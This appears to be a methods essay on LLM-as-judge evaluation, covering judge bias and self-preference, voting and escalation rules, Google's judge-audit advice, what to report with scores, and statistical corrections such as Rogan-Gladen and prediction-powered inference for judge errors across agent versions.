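A rule other than majority vote can help if the judges mostly make one kind of mistake. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, tested 14 models as judges of feedback about code. The models accepted over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Majority voting reduced the largest error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%.

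*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes the opposite problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Its judges flagged so many good responses that only 0.6% of flags were real failures. Russell's team began to flag a response only if every repeated run of the judge failed it. This change, along with softer grading rules and different judge models, cut false flags by 99%. Each team's flagging rule would have made the other team's problem worse.

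*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used the lower of two judges' scores. The agents explained what parts of a neural network do, and the researchers considered accepting a false explanation worse than undervaluing an incomplete one. They also wanted to limit self-preference, because the judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were two of the four models tested. Under this rule, a model can't raise its own result above the other judge's score, but GPT and Gemini were each still scored by only one outside judge, while Claude and Qwen were scored by two.

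For a BrowseComp-style score, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections matter equally, so taking the lower verdict when judges disagree would make sense only if human labels showed that the judges were too lenient.

### How the FACTS Leaderboard grades answers

One part of the FACTS Leaderboard, which Google researchers released in December 2025, has 2,104 factual questions that models answer from memory. Its grading prompt is based on SimpleQA's but adds a fourth label, "unknown", for cases where the judge can't tell whether the answer matches the reference. Cheng and colleagues report that this made grading more accurate, but don't say by how much. An answer labeled "unknown" earns no credit, so the label can make the judge stricter. The results tables don't show how often the judge used it.

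The leaderboard averages three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro for each answer. This reduces the variation between repeated gradings but not the judge's bias. To check for bias, the researchers also tried a panel with one grade each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. The ranking of the tested models stayed the same, so they kept the single judge for simplicity.

This is stronger evidence for the ranking than for the size of the leads, because Cheng and colleagues don't publish the panel's scores. All three judges are also among the models tested, and scored 63.2%, 57.0% and 58.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the reference answers using search, though three people checked each one. If those answers resemble Gemini's usual wording or level of detail, Gemini would have an advantage that changing the judge would not remove.

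The search part has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. An older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, labels each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 83.8%, ahead of GPT-5 with 77.7%, Grok 4 with 75.3% and o3 with 74.8%. Cheng and colleagues report no comparison with human graders or other judges for this part. Gemini 3 Pro's 6.1-point lead is probably too large to come from a judge favoring its own model family, but Grok 4's half-point lead over o3 could easily depend on the judge. Regrading the saved answers with a judge from outside all four developers on the leaderboard would test this and take little compute.

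### Sending doubtful answers to a stronger judge

*Who judges the judges?* (2026) describes another approach, by Jung and colleagues, in which a cheap judge grades every answer and a stronger judge takes over when the first judge's confidence is low. This saves money, but the stronger judge never checks mistakes that the first judge makes with high confidence.

Researchers can instead have two judges grade every answer and have a person review the answers on which they disagree. This may take little work, since Kimi K2 Thinking and the self-judges disagreed on only 41 of 3,384 answers in Aji and colleagues' study. But it also misses errors that both judges make. With two judges from the partly shared example above, a person would read 58 of 1,000 answers and correct the mistakes among them, but 21 shared errors would remain. Replacing the person with a third judge and taking a majority vote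 would leave about 23 errors.

To catch errors that the judges share, a person needs to grade a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree. If the person finds no errors in 100 answers, the error rate among such answers is probably below 3%. Even an error rate that low can matter when two systems are one percentage point apart.

### Giving the judge less to decide

Simple rules can accept exact matches and listed aliases before any answer goes to the judge, and numeric ranges can grade most numerical answers. The same answer then always gets the same grade, at almost no cost. The rules can still be biased. Verga and colleagues noticed that string matching penalised Cohere's Command models for writing dates in the British or Canadian style, because the references used American dates. It is safer to let such rules accept answers but leave rejections to the judge.

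Researchers can also have a program or another model extract the final answer, and show the judge only that answer with the question and the reference. This prevents length, formatting or a persuasive explanation from swaying the judge. Unlike BrowseComp's judge, the extracting model shouldn't see the reference, because it could pick the matching guess if the response lists several.

Extraction can also remove useful context. If an agent gives a film's Japanese title and explains that it is "Spirited Away", a judge that sees only the Japanese title may reject the answer. Researchers could compare scores with and without extraction on the same answers to see which problem is larger.

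Hiding the system's name takes almost no effort, but it made little difference to the model judges' decisions in Ansari and colleagues' medical study. It may matter more for people, who can have opinions about a company. Verga and colleagues hid the names from their human graders, as did Khan and colleagues.

### Google's three-part audit

In October 2026, Google published advice on checking judges, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises. It recommends that teams:

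- run the judge several times on the same output to see whether its scores change
- compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement
- use several judges, either with a separate judge for each criterion or with at least two models grading the same output

Comparing the judge's grades with human grades is the most useful of these practices for finding bias. Repeated runs can miss a consistent bias, as Norman and colleagues found, and two judge models can make the same mistake. Separate judges for accuracy and tone would help more with long reports than with short answers, which are usually graded on only one criterion. Researchers should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, in addition to using a chance-corrected measure such as kappa.

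*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides a public tool for testing judges, so teams don't have to build every check themselves.

### What to publish with a score

A paper should name the exact version of the judge and its settings, including whether it reasons before answering. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of judges, for example, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash with the old prompt twice, and the published rates imply that one entry accepted 82% of the 320 answers and the other 95%. One entry may have the wrong label, or the two may differ in a version or setting that the table leaves out. Readers can't tell which, so they can't reproduce either result.

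The full prompt matters at least as much. GPT-5 accepted 88% of answers with Cheng and colleagues' old prompt and 64% of the same answers with their new one, which they describe as slightly modified. If a paper reported only that GPT-5 was the judge, it would omit a detail that changed the acceptance rate by 24 points in this case. These answers were long, and the effect should be smaller for short ones.

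Papers should also report how many verdicts the program couldn't parse and how it counted them. Kohli assigned random labels to fewer than 0.1% of verdicts, too few to affect the result much. In AICET's study, about 9.7% of judge outputs were malformed or missing. If a benchmark counted that many verdicts as incorrect, an agent with a true accuracy of 80% could lose almost 8 points, and one with a true accuracy of 30% about 3.

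Finally, researchers should release every answer with the judge's verdict. Others can then regrade the answers with a different judge, compare systems question by question and read the cases where judges disagree. Regrading costs far less than running the agents again, and it lets readers check a judge that the original researchers had no reason to doubt. Maintainers of benchmarks with secret questions can't release everything, but they can regrade the answers privately and publish each system's score under each judge.

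## Can a score be corrected for the judge's errors?

A judge's score can be corrected if people grade a sample of the same answers. Their labels show how often the judge errs and in which direction, and a short calculation then adjusts its score on the whole benchmark. But the sample is small, so the adjustment adds an error of its own, and it can make the score less accurate if the labels are for a different system's answers.

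### Choosing which answers people label

A calibration sample is a set of answers with both a human label and a judge's verdict. The simplest design is to pick answers at random, separately for each system. The human graders shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, which could sway them.

Researchers can also sample by verdict, as long as they weight each group by its real size. Suppose a judge accepts 224 of a system's 800 answers, or 28%. People read 100 of the accepted answers and find 99 right, then read 100 of the rejected ones and find 3 right. The estimated accuracy is:

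0.28 × 0.99 + 0.72 × 0.03 = 0.299

Without the weights, the sample overstates the judge's true-acceptance rate. The judge accepted 99 of the 102 right answers in the sample, or 97%. But the 3 it rejected represent about 17 answers in the full set, and the 99 it accepted represent about 222, so the rate is closer to 93%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rejected answers because there are so many of them. It is therefore better to label more rejected than accepted answers for a strict judge like this one, and usually the reverse for a lenient judge.

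Lee and colleagues assume that human graders agree, or settle their disagreements by a fixed rule, and they treat the resulting labels as the truth. If those labels contain mistakes, the correction can move the score toward the wrong value. Suppose 30% of answers are right and the graders mislabel 2% of answers at random. The accuracy according to their labels would be 30.8% on average, so the correction would move even a perfect judge's score from 30% to 30.8%. A second grader can help find such mistakes. Where careful graders still disagree, researchers could correct the score with each grader's labels in turn and publish both results.

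### The Rogan-Gladen estimate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Subtracting *f* from both sides of the accuracy formula, *A* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)·*p*, and dividing by *s* − *f* gives the true accuracy:

*p* = (*A* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

The strict judge from the earlier examples accepts 92% of right answers and 0.5% of wrong ones, and reports an accuracy of 27.95%. The correction recovers the true accuracy:

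*p* = (0.2795 − 0.005) ÷ (0.92 − 0.005) = 0.2745 ÷ 0.915 = 0.30

In practice, *s* and *f* are estimates. If the labelled sample had put *s* at 0.95 instead of 0.92, the corrected score would have been 29.0%. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the standard error of the corrected score:

standard error = √( *A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*²·*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

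Here *n* is the number of judged answers, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people labelled. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error. For the strict judge and 800 judged answers, the formula gives:

| Human labels, half on right and half on wrong answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| None needed, *s* and *f* known exactly | ±3.4 points |
| 200 | ±4.0 points |
| 100 | ±4.5 points |
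| 50 | ±5.3 points |

The margin in the first row comes from having only 800 questions. The rest of each margin comes from not knowing *s* and *f* exactly.

If a small sample contains no judge errors, the formula treats the judge as perfect. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add one acceptance and one rejection to each group before calculating the interval. If the judge rejected all 50 wrong answers in the sample, for example, they would set its false-acceptance rate at 1 in 52, or 1.9%.

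They tested the method in simulations with the judge from their earlier example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true accuracy where the wrong answers the judge accepted offset the right answers it rejected.

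### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a more general method that doesn't estimate *s* and *f* separately. Applied to a judge, it has three steps:

1. Calculate the judge's average score on the answers that people haven't labelled.
2. On a random labelled sample, subtract the judge's score from the human score.
3. Add that difference to the judge's average.

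Suppose people label 200 of 800 answers. The judge accepts 168 of the other 600, or 28%. In the labelled sample, it wrongly rejects 5 answers and wrongly accepts 1, so the human score is 4 answers, or 2 points, higher than the judge's. The corrected accuracy is 28% plus 2 points, or 30%, with a margin of error of about 4.3 points. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 6.3 points.

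Prediction-powered inference works with any pattern of judge errors, provided the labelled sample represents the answers being scored. The Rogan-Gladen estimate only requires *s* and *f* to be the same in the labelled set and the benchmark, so the share of right answers can differ between the two.

Lee and colleagues show why this matters. When their simulated judge grades a system whose true accuracy is 50%, the benchmark score is 60%. If 75% of the labelled answers are right, the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel on the labelled set, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction and leaves the score 10 points too high. The Rogan-Gladen estimate gives the correct 50%. This problem doesn't arise if the labelled answers are a random sample of the system's own answers, and prediction-powered inference is then the safer choice because it requires fewer assumptions about the judge.

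The main weakness of prediction-powered inference is that a poor judge can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the judge's verdicts according to how well they predict the human labels. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's two acceptance rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate. A stratified version lets the rates differ between kinds of answer, which would suit a judge that grades names well but numbers poorly.

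### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit for every method of this kind that gives unbiased estimates. If *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, then each label can be worth at most this many labels used alone:

1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

In the *EvoBrowseComp* comparison of judges, GLM-5's verdicts had a correlation of 0.864 with the experts' verdicts, and those of Kimi-K2.6 without reasoning had a correlation of 0.730. The limits are therefore 3.9 and 2.1, so 100 labels could be equivalent to at most 390 with GLM-5 and 210 with Kimi. These correlations pool answers from many systems, so the limit for a single system could be higher or lower.

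The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of judged answers. If people label 200 answers from a benchmark of 800, only 600 remain. For an estimate of how the system would do on similar questions, this lowers GLM-5's factor from 3.9 to about 2.3.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor can't exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and open-ended conversation, larger savings appeared only when the best models judged much weaker ones. This limit matters less for BrowseComp-style grading, because a judge with the reference answer usually grades far more accurately than the agents answer.

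Correcting a score can give a worse estimate than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen estimate beats using the same number of labels alone, assuming unlimited judged answers. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, the correction never helps when that accuracy is below about 85%. At 90%, it helps when the system's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%, and at 99%, between 1% and 99%. None of the seven judges they tested on preference votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to help, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier preference benchmark.

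### Using one system's error rates to correct another

Labelling answers from every system is expensive, so it is tempting to measure *s* and *f* on one system and use them for all. Fiedler calculates the damage if the rates differ. In the notation used here, correcting system X with system Y's rates shifts X's score by:

( *p*x·(*s*x − *s*ʏ) + (1 − *p*x)·(*f*x − *f*ʏ) ) ÷ *J*ʏ

The top line is the extra credit that X gets because the judge's error rates are different for its answers, and dividing by *J* magnifies it. Suppose X's true accuracy is 30% and the judge accepts 2 points more of its wrong answers than of Y's. X's corrected score is then 1.5 points too high with the strict judge, whose *J* is 0.915, and would be 4.7 points too high with a *J* of 0.3. Any correction that uses the same error rates for both agents magnifies the extra credit this way, because it has to undo the judge's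 shrinking of the true gap.

Fiedler tested this with Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning but not its final answer or the correct answer. Fiedler corrected both models' scores using the judges' error rates measured on Qwen.

| Gemma's lead over Qwen | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores, Mistral Large as judge | −4.6 | −12.7 |
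| Rogan-Gladen with Qwen's error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen with each model's own rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| *PPI++* with each model's own labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the borrowed rates widened a false 13-point deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using each model's own rates removed most of that bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's good reasoning from its bad reasoning (*J* was 0.09). *PPI++* got the direction right but overstated the lead.

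Fiedler recommends publishing *J* for each system, along with the difference between the two values and its confidence interval. A clear difference rules out using shared error rates, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing them is safe. In maths, the shared correction produced a false lead for Qwen even though the interval for the difference included zero.

### Old error rates and new agent versions

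Developers face this problem each time they update an agent, because they already have labels for the old version. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, September 2026) tested whether those labels can be reused. It is the most detailed study of how a judge's errors change from one version of an agent to the next, although none of its agents answers short questions from web searches.

The main data are code patches from 35 public versions of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that runs on many models. Each version tried to fix the same 250 software issues, and automated tests checked whether each fix worked. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol then judged the patches from the issue description alone. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through. Before collecting any verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of old and new versions to compare, which gave 60 comparisons across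 the three judges.

The judges' error rates varied widely between agents. Gemini accepted 7.5% of one agent's failed patches and 95% of another's. On the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. A later test with eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern.

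The judges therefore tended to overrate new versions relative to old ones. Changes in the judges' error rates added an average of 6.8 points to the new version's lead. The judges also understated true improvements, which offset part of this effect and left a net error of 2.8 points in the new version's favour. In one pair, the new version's solve rate was 0.4 points lower than the old one's, but GPT-5 mini scored it 8.0 points higher and GPT-6 Sol 9.6 points higher.

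Reusing the old version's error rates made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The average error rose from 3.8 points to 19.5, and 35% of the corrected scores fell below 0% or above 100% before Li limited them to that range. The judges' *J* was typically only 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied every error by about three to five. Sampling noise caused some of the increase. In simulations where the judges treated all versions alike, the correction still raised the average error by about 70%, compared with a more than fivefold increase in the real data.

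Two smaller datasets gave the same result to different degrees:

| Data | Correct outcome decided by | Average error, raw | Average error with another agent's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 coding agents, 250 issues | Automated tests | 3.8 points | 19.5 points |
| Four web agents, 1,106 attempts | Human experts | 4.3 points | 6.7 points |
| Two customer-service agents, 155 tasks | Final state of a database | About a quarter of the corrected error | 28 points (airline), 46 points (retail) |

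An agent's habits can also change a judge's errors, as the customer-service data show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on the retail tasks was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, scored GPT-4o 17.8 points higher than Claude. Claude often used a tool and replied to the customer in the same turn, which the shop's policy forbids but which doesn't affect the official score. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in almost a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations, and never when it rejected GPT-4o's.

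The outcomes treated as correct are uncertain. The human experts agreed on only 89.3% of the web attempts that two of them labelled. Li also had GPT-5.5 review 175 patches that failed the tests but most judges had accepted, and it accepted 41 of them. Adjusting for such cases lowered the judges' average false-acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 points, so faulty tests probably don't explain the main result.

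The damage should be much smaller for short answers with a reference, because dividing by a *J* above 0.9 barely magnifies errors. But error rates measured on an older version of an agent can still mislead. Suppose a new version of a search agent is no more accurate than the old one, at 30%, but states its final answers more clearly, so the strict judge accepts 97% of its right answers instead of 92%. The raw scores show a false gain of 1.5 points, from 27.95% to 29.45%. Correcting both with the old rates gives 30.0% and 31.6%, so the false gain remains. A developer could detect it only with labels on the new version's answers, and would then no longer need the old labels.

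### When is a correction worth its labels?

A correction improves a score when it removes more bias than the noise it adds. Let *e* be the share of verdicts that are wrong and *b* the resulting bias in the score. If people label *n* random answers out of *N* and add the average human-minus-judge difference to the judge's score on all *N*, the typical error that remains is:

√( (*e* − *b*²) ÷ *n* × (1 − *n*/*N*) )

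The table applies this to three invented judges scoring a system with a true accuracy of 30% on 800 questions. The lenient judge accepts 99% of right answers and 8% of wrong ones.

| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Bias in raw score | Labels needed to break even | Typical error after 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5.9% | +5.3 points | 20 | 1.5 points |
| Strict | 2.75% | −2.05 points | 60 | 1.0 point |
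| Balanced | 1.0% | +0.4 points | 351 | 0.6 points |

With 200 labels, a correction clearly helps the lenient and strict judges but makes the balanced judge's score slightly less accurate. When answers are longer, fewer labels can be enough to justify a correction. In the fire-safety study, where GPT-4o's score was 9.9 points too low, about a dozen labels would have been enough to make the corrected score as accurate as the uncorrected one.

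Researchers don't know the judge's bias in advance, so for a benchmark of several hundred short answers, a sensible start is to have people grade a random sample of 100 to 200 answers per system. If nearly all the judge's errors go the same way, the correction is probably worth making. If there are only a few errors and they roughly cancel, the raw score is probably the better estimate, and the sample is still useful because it shows that the bias is small. When two systems are within a point or two of each other, even 200 labels per system may not show which is better. People may then have to grade the answers to every question on which the judge's verdicts for the two systems differ, plus a sample of the rest.

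To compare two systems, people should label both systems' answers to the same questions. Suppose the systems' results differ on a quarter of a 500-question benchmark and their true accuracies are 5 points apart. Li estimates that an 80% chance of detecting the gap requires labels on 305 questions without a judge and 276 with a judge like those that graded the web agents. Judges help less with comparing two systems than with scoring one because similar systems succeed and fail on mostly the same questions. On the coding tasks, *PPI++* made the confidence interval from 80 labelled tasks only about 5% narrower than it was with labels alone, while plain prediction-powered inference made it a third wider.

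A good short-answer judge would reduce the labelling far more. By the same formula, the strict judge would cut the 305 labelled questions to about 120, if its error rates are the same for both systems and its mistakes on one system's answers are unrelated to its mistakes on the other's. That would be enough to show which system did better on these 500 questions. Without a judge, showing that the same system would also do better on new questions would take 778 labelled questions by Li's calculation, which is more than the benchmark contains.
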